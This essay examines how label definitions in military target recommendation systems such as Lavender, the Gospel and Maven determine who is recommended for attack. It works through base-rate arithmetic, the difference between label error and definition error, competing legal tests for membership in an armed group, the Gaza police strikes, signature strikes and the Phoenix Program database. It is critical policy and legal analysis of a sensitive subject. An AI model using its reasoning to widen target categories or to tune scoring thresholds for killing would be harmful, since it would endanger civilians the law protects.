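# How label definitions shape military target recommendation systems

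## What a target recommendation system does and where labels enter it

A target recommendation system is software that proposes people or objects for attack and leaves the decision to a human, unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects and strikes targets by itself once someone has activated it. Target recommendation systems are one kind of military decision-support system. Armed forces have used decision-support systems for decades to watch for aircraft, allocate supplies and compare plans. They want software that recommends targets largely because they collect more data than their analysts can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery.

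The software needs categories to propose targets. Each category has a label, such as "operative" in a person's record or "naval facility" in a building's, and a label definition, the rule that determines which cases receive the label. Lawyers and governments disagree about where several of these categories end. For example, an armed group that governs territory employs policemen and clerks as well as fighters, and whoever decides how many of them count as "operatives" partly decides whom the military may attack. That decision can come long before anyone looks at a particular person.

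### From data to a strike

Older decision-support software follows written rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same input. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large collections of data. Somebody has to write a label's definition into a rule-based system as a condition, which anyone with access can read, whereas in a learning system the definition is implicit in the examples it learns from.

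One kind of target recommendation system learns to rank people. A military collects data such as phone records, contacts, chat groups and addresses, and stores each resident's data as a row of features. Analysts label some rows "operative" based on earlier intelligence. A training algorithm then adjusts a model until it gives high scores to rows like the labelled ones and low scores to other rows. The military uses the model to score everyone else. Officers choose the threshold score above which the system recommends a person as a target, and a human reviewer accepts or rejects each recommendation. If the reviewer accepts one, staff still have to find the person, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain an order to strike.

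The score measures how closely a person resembles the labelled examples, which are the system's only source of information about what an operative is. If the analysts labelled only men who had fired rockets, a high score means that the person resembles those men. If they also labelled the group's accountants, it could also mean that the person resembles an accountant, although the screen displays the same word and number.

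A written rule depends on its definitions in the same way, but the dependence is easier to see. In *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott imagines a crude rule that lists any male of fighting age who is connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Removing the word "administrative" would shorten the list, even though nobody in the territory had changed their behavior. Elliott thinks the full rule would reveal little about whether a military may attack a person on the list, and that killing someone based on its output alone would be criminal.

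### People, buildings and data feeds

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) criticize debates about "military AI" for treating very different tools as one, and they distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. Some nominating systems rank people. The best-known is Lavender, which the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza to score residents by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The military describes it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Other systems mark buildings and structures, including The Gospel, another Israeli system, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024).

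Systems that recommend people as targets can go wrong in different ways from systems that recommend buildings, even where their software is similar. A person's label usually describes membership or role, which a photograph can't show, whereas a building's label describes its use, which may change while the building itself stays the same.

Other platforms fuse many data feeds on one screen. The main example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and one command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. On such a platform, image-recognition models label objects in satellite or drone video, analysts validate the labels, and a user can then pick an aircraft and order the strike without changing systems. The labels therefore come from many places, and different offices may have written their definitions for different purposes. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for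 analysing data, as the Pentagon's AI chief put it in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Any differences between definitions now matter more, because a label that once stayed inside one of those systems can reach whoever plans a strike.

Wood and colleagues concede that software for processing intelligence and software for nominating targets can make exactly the same mistakes, and that the difference lies in how people use the output.

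### Wolf's stages of verification

The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025), legal scholar Renato Wolf asks what that duty requires of a military that uses recommendation software. Wolf divides the process into stages, each of which can put a civilian on the target list.

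Targeting begins with legal qualification, in which the military decides whom or what it may lawfully attack. Lawyers and commanders can qualify targets one at a time ("this bridge") or collectively ("all active members of armed group X"). Wolf concentrates on collective qualification, which creates a class of targets and leaves someone else to work out who belongs to it. The military then chooses whether to do this with soldiers who meet people face to face, analysts with files, or software with a human reviewer. Wolf sees no inherent reason why the software must make more mistakes than the alternatives.

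Someone then selects the features used to sort people. A feature can be the very thing that makes a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for the group. More often it is a proxy, an observable feature used in place of the one that matters legally. A uniform is a proxy because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the enemy's forces, not because of their clothes. It is a very good proxy in a war between regular armies. In the classification stage, the software sorts people and a human confirms or rejects the results.

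The remaining step is identification and location, which means establishing that the person in this house is the person on the list. Mistakes here can be separate from the earlier ones. NATO aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because planners had mistaken it for a different building, not because anyone had classed embassies as military objectives. Wolf adds that a soldier in the field typically needs either classification or identification, and seldom both. For example, a soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform doesn't need to know his name, while one hunting a named commander only has to identify him. Software that picks names out of records has to do both and can make mistakes in either step.

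A definition is fixed at two points in this sequence, both before anyone locates a target. It is fixed in words at legal qualification, and again in working form when features are chosen. With a learning system, people mostly choose features indirectly, by supplying labelled examples from which the algorithm derives them. Wolf's scheme treats labelling as part of feature selection rather than as a separate stage. The two versions of the definition may not match. For example, lawyers may approve attacks on active members of an armed wing while the analysts' examples come from a payroll that includes the sanitation department. The threshold and the human check later move the boundary in practice, because the threshold determines how closely a person must resemble the examples and the check determines what else a reviewer asks.

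Wolf says little about legal qualification, reasoning that states do not appear to use AI for it and that the duty is the same with or without software. Wolf seems right about the legal duty, but a scoring system applies a definition to every resident on whom there are records, not just to the people a patrol meets.

### Counting mistakes

In an invented example, an armed group governs a territory of 1,000,000 adults. Of these, 10,000 are its fighters, and another 10,000 are police, civil defence workers and clerks who work for its administration but do not fight. The remaining 980,000 neither fight for the group nor work for its administration.

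Suppose that a military wants to find the fighters and only the fighters. The base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the category, is then 1%. A false positive is a non-fighter whom the system recommends, and a false negative is a fighter whom it misses. Three rates follow:

- Precision is the share of recommended people who are fighters.
- The false positive rate is the share of all non-fighters whom the system recommends.
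- The false negative rate is the share of all fighters whom it misses.

Precision is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but its denominator is the number of people on the list, while the false positive rate's denominator is the 990,000 people who should not be on it.

Legal writing often uses "rate of false positives" for the share of recommendations that are wrong. Statisticians call that the false discovery rate, and it equals one minus precision. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a medical review, warns that "false positive rate" and "false discovery rate" are not interchangeable. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" in both senses. Wolf introduces it as the rate at which non-targets are classified as targets, which is the statisticians' false positive rate. Later, Wolf imagines a set of features that half of all real targets display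 in full. In this example, anyone who displays them all is a target with 99% probability, and Wolf gives the rate of false positives as 1 in 100, which is a false discovery rate.

In the invented territory the two readings of "1 in 100" come apart badly:

| | 1 in 100 recommendations is wrong | 1 in 100 non-fighters is recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Non-fighters on the list | about 50 | 9,900 |
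| Precision | 99% | 34% |
| False positive rate | about 0.005% | 1% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 50% |

The gap comes from the base rate. Non-fighters outnumber fighters 99 to 1, so even a small fraction of them is many people. The effect is strong even when the category is less rare. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* describes 1,000 scientific tests, of which 100 concern real effects. With a false positive rate of 5%, the tests yield 45 false alarms and 80 true findings, so 36% of the apparent discoveries are false.

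Precision measured in a trial therefore also does not carry over to a population with a different base rate. In a trial on 10,000 fighters and 10,000 non-fighters, the system in the right-hand column would list 5,000 fighters and 100 non-fighters, a precision of 98%. In the territory as a whole, its precision is 34% with the same error rates.

### Label error and definition error

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing who the fighters are. In practice, developers compare the system's output with labels, which can fail in two different ways.

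A label error occurs when a case has the wrong label under the definition in use, such as when analysts record a baker as an operative because he shares a name with a fighter. If the definition itself doesn't match the legal category it is meant to express, that is a definition error. Suppose the definition of an operative covers everyone on an armed group's payroll, but the legal category includes only people who fight. Analysts who record a clerk in the group's water office as an operative have then applied the definition correctly, even though the clerk is outside the legal category.

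Eran Tal, a philosopher of science, draws a closely related distinction for medicine in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023). Tal describes a chain from the quantity a decision-maker cares about, to the labels the designers intended, to the labels they actually got and the data as recorded. Faults in the later links are recording errors and label bias. Tal calls a mismatch between the quantity of interest and the intended labels "target specification bias", and it persists even when every label is perfect.

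Tal's main illustration is a model from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at greatest risk. A companion model trained on the same data learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The death records were accurate, but doctors had been sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. Physicians wanted to know who would die if all patients received equal care, but the labels recorded who had died under the care they had received.

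If mix-ups like the baker's are random, a model trained on many more cases will tend to average them out, and a better model may even flag the baker's row as unusual. Label errors with a common cause, such as an informant who denounces his rivals, are harder to average out, but checking the files against the definition can still expose them. More data does not help with the clerk, because every additional case is labelled under the same payroll rule. The model receives more examples of clerks correctly labelled "operative", and a better model reproduces the rule more faithfully. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) writes Y* for the outcome that experts and policymakers care about and Y for the recorded stand-in. Training on more of Y brings a model closer to Y but does not change the distance between Y and Y*.

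Ordinary testing can also miss a definition error, because the test labels follow the same rule as the training labels. In the invented territory, a model that applied the payroll definition perfectly would list 20,000 people, half of them not fighters, and still score 100% precision with no false negatives. Label errors, by contrast, tend to affect test results. In simulations of a good diagnostic test, *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* found that every measure of the test's apparent performance fell as the reference diagnoses became less certain.

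The parallel with medicine is imperfect. Tal thinks better labels alone can never wholly solve the problem in medicine, because nobody can record what would have happened to a patient under different care. A military can replace a payroll definition with a narrower one, provided that somebody notices the need. The human reviewer is not well placed to notice it. An operator who checks the clerk's file against the current definition of an operative will find the clerk's name on the payroll and approve the recommendation.

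## The legal and policy categories that labels stand for

Putting the water-office clerk on a target list is a definition error only if the law protects him, and lawyers disagree about how far it protects people who work for an armed group without fighting. They agree that international humanitarian law, the rules on how to wage war, separates members of armed forces from civilians. An army may attack enemy soldiers at any time, even while they sleep, unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, but it may not target civilians.

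Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, defines civilians by exclusion, as everyone outside the armed forces except inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invading army. Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, but both accept the principle behind this rule.

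A person can become a lawful target through status, as a member of a fighting force, or through conduct. Under the treaty's wording, conduct makes someone a lawful target only temporarily, which is hard to represent in a database. The label "operative" stays in a resident's record until somebody removes it, while "taking a direct part in hostilities" might have to expire the same evening. Systems that score people from stored records therefore rely mostly on the law of membership.

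Domestic law determines who belongs to a national army, and uniforms make membership visible, but no statute lists the members of an armed group. Gaggioli (2018), in *Targeting Individuals Belonging to an Armed Group*, separates the question of what counts as an organized armed group from that of who belongs to one. Governments usually answer the first question before any software is involved, but the second has at least three competing answers.

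### The Red Cross test

The International Committee of the Red Cross held five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts, to clarify what direct participation means. Its legal adviser, Nils Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, then set out the organization's own reading, which binds no state and does not always follow the majority of the experts. On this reading, an act is direct participation only if it meets all of these criteria:

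- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- Direct causation: the act is likely to cause that harm in one causal step, or it is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

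Whether an act counts as taking a direct part in hostilities depends mostly on its causal link to the harm. Planting a homemade bomb counts, but assembling it in a workshop or smuggling in the components does not, even though the explosion could not have happened without that work. Cooking for fighters is also indirect, even at the front. A lookout at an ambush does take a direct part, even if the ambush would have worked without him, because he is part of the operation that causes the harm. The experts disagreed about bomb-making by armed groups, and some thought it could amount to preparing a specific attack.

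Membership in an armed group also depends on direct participation. Melzer uses "armed group" to mean only the fighting wing of a movement, which may have political and humanitarian wings too. The group's members are the people with a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves preparing, commanding or carrying out acts of direct participation. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped for such a role can qualify before his first attack. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists do not qualify unless they also take part in operations. A trained man who has returned to civilian life is, like a reservist, a civilian until the group calls him back.

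The best argument for this test is that it should reduce error, because a person's function is at least something they do. Armed groups are secretive, and people have looser or tighter ties to them through family, clan or coercion. Melzer argues that such ties are too open to mistakes and abuse to decide whom an army may kill. Stretching "direct" participation to cover everything that helps the war effort would also strip much of the population of protection, since farmers and taxpayers help too.

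### The American test

The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) allows attacks on anyone who is "formally or functionally" part of an armed group engaged in hostilities. A rank, an oath, a uniform or a name on a captured list can indicate formal membership. Because members hide these signs, the manual also lists indirect ones, such as entering safehouses closed to outsiders or traveling along the group's clandestine routes. Functional membership covers people who follow the group's directions, who fight for it often enough, or who do work resembling "combat, combat support, or combat service support" in a national army. Combat service support includes supply and administration.

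In Wolf's terms, the manual's list mixes features that make a person a lawful target, such as commanding a mortar team, with proxies for those features, such as using a certain mountain road. Using the road is only evidence, and it is weak evidence where farmers use the road too. A lawyer reading the list can tell features from proxies, but nothing distinguishes them once they are columns in a dataset.

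The strongest American argument is parity with national armies. An enemy may lawfully kill an army's supply clerk in his sleep, so a narrow test gives an armed group's supply clerk better protection than a soldier in the same job. The manual adds that a group can reassign its people to combat at any time. It also rejects a "revolving door", under which someone who fights every night would regain immunity every morning. The Department of Defense warns that such a rule could weaken the protection of everyone else. The manual quotes the military lawyer Kenneth Watkin on bomb cells in Iraq, which needed scouts, safe houses and vehicles. Watkin thought it artificial to single out the person who places the bomb.

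Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group in the DoD Law of War Manual* accepts the parity argument and finds the overall approach reasonable, but objects to the manual's indicators of membership. Several come from court cases about whom the United States could detain at Guantanamo Bay. The power to detain is broader than the power to kill, and American judges tend to defer to the government in such cases. One court called a stay at an al-Qaeda guesthouse "overwhelming" evidence of membership, but people living in territory governed by an armed group may have to use its guesthouses and roads. The manual also doesn't warn that some groups run civilian services. Reading the indicators broadly can even reverse the imbalance, because a civilian contractor who feeds a national army keeps civilian status, while someone who feeds an armed group might not.

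These objections challenge the evidence of membership more than the category itself. One can think that a guerrilla quartermaster is a lawful target and still refuse to infer that someone is a member from a stay at a guesthouse. The objections still matter to anyone building a target recommendation system, because the model takes that evidence as input.

### The Israeli Supreme Court and Israeli practice

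A third approach comes from *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*, the Supreme Court of Israel's 2006 judgment on the country's policy of targeted killings. The court treated the conflict as international and regarded members of independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians. Its broad reading of "for such time" limited the extra protection that civilian status would seem to give them over the Red Cross test. In a passage that Melzer quotes, the court says a person who has made an organization his "home" and commits a chain of attacks remains a lawful target during the rests between them, because each rest is preparation for the next attack.

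The court held that a civilian who took part in hostilities once or sporadically and then broke away is protected from attack. It saw a wide gray area between such a person and a committed fighter, where each case must be examined individually. It also interpreted direct participation broadly, to include people who plan an attack, decide on it or send the attacker. The army, however, needs well-founded information before it attacks, may not kill a civilian it could arrest without undue risk, and must have each attack independently investigated afterwards.

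This reading keeps a suspect in the civilian category, with its safeguards, and still stops someone who fights regularly from regaining immunity every night. But it can't be written down as a labelling rule, so analysts who must mark 100,000 rows "yes" or "no" have no rule to apply to the gray cases.

The Israeli government has since taken a simpler position. Its official report on the 2014 war in Gaza treats members of organized armed groups as lawful targets because of their membership alone, with no need to show that they took part in a chain of attacks. This is close to the American view, and it makes the decision to treat someone as a lawful target depend entirely on how analysts establish membership.

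### Doubt

Article 50 also says that if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat the person as one. The Red Cross guidance applies the same presumption to doubts about whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only where "substantial doubt" remains.

The December 2016 text of the US Law of War Manual stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", according to Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War*. The Pentagon's 2023 update, announced in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, replaced this with a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, but did not change the membership test. Some American military lawyers had long held that the law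 required no such presumption and that adopting one would be unwise, and Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) calls the new presumption a "misnomer".

None of these texts gives a numerical threshold for doubt. The presumption of civilian status seems to forbid recommending a man as a target merely because nothing in his file marks him as a civilian. But it does not settle whether an 80% probability of membership leaves too much doubt to attack, so whoever chooses the system's threshold has to decide.

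### Five people under three tests

Suppose five residents of the invented territory come up for labelling. None is fighting at the moment, and the analysts know the facts.

| Person | Red Cross guidance | US manual | Israeli Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket crew member | Target at any time while in the role | Target at any time | Target throughout a chain of attacks, rests included |
| Recruiter | Civilian, unless recruiting for a particular attack | Probably a target | Unclear |
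| Police officer who deals with ordinary crime | Civilian | Civilian, unless counted as a member | Civilian |
| Civil defence worker | Civilian | Probably civilian, with the same proviso | Civilian |
| Former member | Civilian once the role has ended | Target until the break is clear | Civilian after a full or long break, otherwise case by case |

A rocket crew member is easy to classify, while a neighbor who once helped carry a launcher is harder. But even the American manual protects the neighbor afterwards if he will not do it again.

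The tests differ most on recruiters. Melzer classes recruiting as building up a group's capacity, which is indirect participation, although some of the experts disagreed. The American manual does not mention recruiters, but national armies have them in uniform, so comparing the role with a soldier's job suggests that recruiters are members. The Israeli court, in a passage that the Department of Defense quotes, asked about "those who enlist" an attacker, but its answer referred to those who sent him. That answer presumably covers a recruiter who picks a man for tomorrow's bombing, but it may not cover one who hands out leaflets at a university.

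The order in which analysts apply the American rules matters for the police officer. The manual lists ordinary police work among the activities that are not direct participation, but that list applies only to civilians, and the manual does not count members of armed groups as civilians. An officer who answers to the group's interior ministry follows "directions issued by the group or its leaders", which is one of the indicators of functional membership. If analysts check membership first, they may treat the officer as a member and never consider the police example.

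The civil defence worker, who digs people out of rubble and puts out fires, has a stronger claim to protection. The manual treats impartial humanitarian assistance as protected, and Additional Protocol I gives civil defence organizations special protection. The same indicator could still flag him, and Lavender's training data reportedly included civil defence workers.

The Red Cross and American tests differ on who must prove that a former member has left the group. Under the Red Cross guidance, moving away from the group for good and returning to civilian life is enough, and doubt counts in his favor. The American manual requires him to show the opposing forces "clearly and affirmatively" that he has left, for instance by joining a reconciliation program and swearing loyalty to the government. The passage of time helps him only alongside other signs. Just Security points out that few people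 could do this while living under the group's rule, and that the manual's wording might let forces strike on outdated intelligence. Under the American test, a five-year-old "operative" label in a database stands until something contradicts it, whereas under the Red Cross test somebody has to find out whether the man still has the role.

### Gaza's police in 2008 and 2009

The question of how to classify police officers arose on a large scale on December 27, 2008, when Israel opened a three-week war in Gaza with air strikes on police stations. A UN fact-finding mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone examined attacks on six police facilities, four of which were hit in the first minutes. The six attacks killed 99 police officers and nine members of the public. The mission counted about 240 police officers killed during the whole war, more than a sixth of the Palestinian dead.

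Nobody disputed that Israel had struck the police on purpose. The Israeli government argued in its official account of July 2009 that Gaza's police were part of Hamas's armed forces. Hamas had set up a militia called the Executive Force in 2006 and merged it into the police after seizing Gaza in 2007. Israel also cited a study of 343 members of the security forces who had been killed. The study identified 286 as members of armed groups and 27 more as belonging to units in infantry training, 91% in all. A police spokesman had spoken of orders to "face the enemy" if Israel invaded. He told the UN mission that this meant keeping order and getting food to people.

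The mission accepted that Hamas had recruited many officers from among its supporters and that some might also have belonged to armed groups. It still found that the police were a civilian law-enforcement agency and that the officers killed on the first day had not been taking a direct part in hostilities. In 2010 Hamas's interior minister, Fathi Hammad, was quoted as saying that the 250 people killed at police headquarters had belonged to Hamas and other factions. His remark supports the Israeli claim about affiliation but does not establish whether the men had a combat function.

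The two sides disagreed partly about facts and partly about what makes a police force military. The Red Cross guidance partly supports each side. Under it, a state's police lose civilian status when the state incorporates their units into its armed forces, regardless of what individual officers do. In an armed group's forces, status depends instead on each person's function, and membership of the institution is weak evidence of that status.

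The label given to police officers also changed the war's casualty statistics. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem counted 1,387 Palestinian dead, of whom 773 had not taken part in hostilities and 330 had. It could not classify 36 and put 248 police officers in a separate category. Those who took no part in hostilities make up 56% of the dead if the officers are counted as fighters and 74% if they are counted as civilians.

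### Objects and the "war-sustaining" dispute

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets a two-part test for whether a building or other object is a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A label such as "naval facility" is at best evidence for the first part. A disused naval base might keep the label for years without contributing to military action, and no label can show in advance whether destroying the base would bring a military advantage on a given day. When the use of a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is in doubt, the protocol presumes that the use is civilian.

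The main dispute is over what an object must contribute to in order to count as a military objective. The United States includes objects that sustain a war as well as those used to fight it. Its manual notes that states have regarded oil refineries and storage as military objectives. It cites the 1999 Kosovo war, in which NATO destroyed or badly damaged all of Yugoslavia's refineries. Refineries make fuel for tanks, so many lawyers who reject the American position would accept some of those strikes. They disagree with the United States over objects whose only contribution is money. From 2015, for example, the United States bombed tanker trucks and cash stores belonging to the Islamic State, which paid its fighters partly out of oil sales.

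One argument for the wide reading is that cutting off an armed group's pay may weaken it with fewer deaths than fighting it street by street. But farms and banks also earn money for a war, so if revenue counts, the category covers almost all of an economy. The narrow reading better fits the wording of Article 52, which refers to "military action". Melzer draws a similar line for people, treating finance and farm production as "war-sustaining" activities that do not cause civilians to lose their protection.

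A label on an object does not carry over to the people inside it. The American manual, though broad, treats workers in a munitions factory far from the fighting as civilians. An enemy may bomb the factory, and the workers risk dying there, but it may not target them at home. A system that applied a building's label to everyone whose phone is regularly inside would erase that distinction.

### Categories made by policy

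Some categories come from policy rather than treaties. American commanders can have a force "declared hostile" in their rules of engagement, which allows soldiers to attack its members without waiting for a hostile act. US troops in Iraq were issued a card in 2003 with instructions to shoot an unarmed enemy soldier who does nothing but stare. Only certain officials may make such a declaration, which is supposed to follow the law. *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025) stresses that a government cannot make people lawful targets simply by designating them as such.

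"Military-aged male" has even less legal meaning. It describes a man or older boy who looks old enough to fight, and neither age nor sex makes anyone a lawful target. The term can still shape a decision to attack. In February 2010, an American drone crew followed three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. According to transcripts that the Los Angeles Times published in 2011, image analysts reported 21 military-aged males, no women and two possible children. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles. The passengers were civilians, including women and small children. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23.

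American forces and the CIA have also carried out "signature strikes", attacks on unidentified people whose behavior fits a pattern. Some patterns, such as loading weapons for an attack, come close to the legal test, while others are proxies for it. In 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the New York Times reported complaints inside the government that the criteria were too lax, because men loading fertilizer onto a truck might be bomb-makers or farmers. In 2013 the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller examined 14 reported signatures and found that some satisfied the law if the evidence was good, but that being a military-aged male in an area of known terrorist activity did not.

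Several officials told Becker and Shane that the Obama administration's method for counting deaths in effect treated all military-aged males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent afterwards. Counterterrorism officials defended the logic, saying that people found with a senior al-Qaeda figure were probably up to no good. The administration denied in 2013, and again in July 2016, that it deemed every military-aged male near a target a combatant. With the 2016 denial, it reported that 473 strikes outside active war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. Outside groups' estimates of non-combatant deaths ranged from about 200 to about 900.

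The denial and the report could both be true. Counting men as combatants unless evidence shows otherwise is different from counting every man as a combatant, but it can produce nearly the same total where nobody investigates. The records that would settle the question are secret.

A counting rule of this kind would also spoil any later test of a target recommendation system. Suppose a strike on two known fighters kills ten men. Under the reported rule, all ten are recorded as combatants unless evidence clears some of the other eight. Without such evidence, precision computed from the record would be 100%, when the true figure could be as low as 20%. If developers then trained a model on these records, up to eight bystanders would be labeled as combatants in its training data.

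Official counts of civilian deaths still depend on whom they cover. The Pentagon acknowledged in 2026 that its operations had killed 153 civilians the previous year. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), that number excludes the people killed in air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The administration had told Congress in 2025 that it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and regarded the people it killed on such boats as "unlawful combatants".

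## What research on classification shows about such categories

Lawyers argue about where a category such as "member of an armed group" should end. Sociologists and philosophers have studied how organizations arrive at their categories and what happens to people once those categories are in use. Most of this research concerns medicine and government paperwork, and some of it applies to targeting better than the rest.

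### Whom a category suits

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), the information systems scholars Bowker and Star examine the international list of diseases, nurses' records and South Africa's racial registers. They argue that every category favors one point of view and silences another, and that this is unavoidable but dangerous. One of their examples is a health insurer's list of medical procedures. Doctors wanted many narrow categories so they could bill for each procedure separately, while hospital administrators and data-entry staff wanted a few broad ones that were quicker to process. Either list would have described medicine accurately, and outsiders saw only the finished forms and the codebook.

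In the invented territory, an officer who wants to break the armed group's hold on power has reason to put the water-office clerk in the same category as the fighters, since both help keep the group in charge. An aid agency that needs the taps to work has reason to separate them. The payroll definition of "operative" suits the officer. In targeting, though, the people in the category can't bargain over it as the doctors could. Even under apartheid, more than 100,000 South Africans formally appealed against their racial classification, though officials rejected most of the appeals, whereas someone on a target list normally doesn't know there is anything to appeal against.

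Every scheme also needs somewhere to put the cases that don't fit. The disease list has "not elsewhere classified" entries throughout, but never as a top-level heading, so that uncertain cases don't pile up in one place. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, describes what such entries can hide. Australia and New Zealand's list of occupations has 77 such entries for jobs with too few holders to matter statistically. Under that rule, "prime minister" would belong in one of them. In the early years of AIDS, when officials thought of it as a disease of gay men, patients who had caught it from blood transfusions remained unexplained cases for several years. Star concludes that nobody can sort out the cases in a leftover category without finding out more about the people in it than the numbers show.

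A target recommendation system with two labels, "operative" and "other", has no place for doubtful cases. B'Tselem could give Gaza's police officers their own category in its casualty count, but analysts who prepare training data for such a system have to give each officer one of the two labels, and afterwards nobody can tell which labels were in doubt. "Other" is a leftover category, as "civilian" is in treaty law. The law presumes that people are civilians in cases of doubt, but a model that scores resemblance to operatives has no such rule unless somebody builds one in.

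Bowker and Star's third finding is that people stop noticing a scheme once other work depends on it. The first international disease list had about 200 entries because no more would fit on census sheets at the time. Statisticians who used the list later had no reason to suspect that paper size had helped determine what counted as a separate disease. A target database may likewise have room for only one affiliation per person because an earlier program needed only one.

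### The Phoenix records

A database from a Vietnam War targeting program shows all of this. South Vietnam and the United States set up the Phoenix Program in 1968 to coordinate the hunt for what they called the Viet Cong infrastructure, the civilian side of the communist insurgency. Critics called it an assassination program, while an official CIA defense, *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix*, called it "an intelligence coordination mechanism".

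In *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, the political scientist Rex Douglass (2015) analyzes the program's final database, which covers July 1970 to December 1972. He reports that it holds up to 45 attributes on each of 73,712 suspects. Staff in district and province offices coded dossiers and reports, and the national police transferred the codes to punch cards and then to an IBM mainframe. By the end, the government had killed 15,438 of the suspects and captured 22,215, another 12,103 had defected, and the rest were at large. Program staff called killings, captures and defections "neutralization".

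Each suspect had one of 485 jobs from an official codebook, the Greenbook. The jobs were nested, so a code might mean "personnel" within the Liberation Women's Association, within the National Liberation Front. Some of the jobs were in guerrilla units, but others were in tax collection, propaganda, youth work or medical care. Many people in these nonmilitary jobs would be civilians under the Red Cross test, which came decades later. The codebook included them deliberately, because the program's purpose was to dismantle the insurgency's nonmilitary organizations.

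The program also graded suspects. Grade A covered Communist Party members and people in leadership posts, and grade B covered trained volunteers. Douglass filled in the grades from the codebook's entry for each job, so in this analysis two people with the same job title have the same grade, whatever they had done.

Nearly half the cells in the database are blank. Douglass used a clustering algorithm, which needs no predefined categories, to group the rows and columns by which cells were missing. This separated two kinds of record that the database's documentation does not mention. About two thirds were "neutralization records", which staff filled in after a suspect was killed or captured, or defected. The rest were "biographical records" of people still at large, which Douglass calls "a kind of growing wish list". Of the suspects on the most-wanted list, 65% were still at large, while about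 half of the people the program neutralized had not been on any list beforehand.

Treating missing information as a "no" can ruin an analysis. In 2007 the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used the same database to ask whether stronger evidence against suspects put them in more danger. They measured evidence by whether a suspect was "confirmed", meaning that three sources or one irrefutable source had identified the person. Confirmed suspects appeared much less likely to be neutralized, which suggested that the guilty were safer than the innocent. But the original computer stored "confirmed" as a one or a zero, and a later conversion turned every zero into "no", even where it meant missing information. All 48,074 neutralization records therefore counted as unconfirmed. Douglass found that the result depended entirely on this error.

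Douglass then placed the suspects on a few axes according to their other attributes. The first axis, which accounted for 56% of the variation, ran from unknown volunteers caught in sweeps to senior party members on the most-wanted list. The second, which accounted for 18%, ran from defection to killing. When Douglass grouped the 30 largest sections of the insurgency by their positions on these axes, the groups roughly matched functions that American intelligence had described: fighting, leadership, village administration and logistics. Douglass treats the match as an outside check on the data.

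The match is good evidence that the offices coded and treated similar jobs in similar ways, but weaker evidence that the people held those jobs, because the axes come partly from what the government did to those people. The "fighting" group contains the Liberation Farmers Association as well as the guerrilla units, and its sections shared low rank and a high chance of being killed. Douglass concedes that if officials had faked the records, they were "at least doing it in a consistent and creative way".

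The records also depended on who filed the paperwork. Two local militias and the Special Police accounted for two thirds of the killings and captures, while American and South Korean units reported few suspects, probably because they had their own reporting channels. For 7,249 neutralized suspects, the database lists the source of identification as "other". The explanation was written in a comment on the back of the worksheet and never entered into the database.

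Headquarters also set numerical goals for the offices. The CIA's *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled 'The Phoenix Program'* defended these goals as no more arbitrary than those of other programs and said they included an extra margin as an incentive. The online encyclopedia Citizendium's entry *Phoenix Program* objects that commanders measured success by the number of neutralizations and turned that number into quotas, which encouraged conduct that alienated the population. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* (2009) takes a position between the program's admirers and its critics, concluding that it made real contributions but did the United States substantial political harm.

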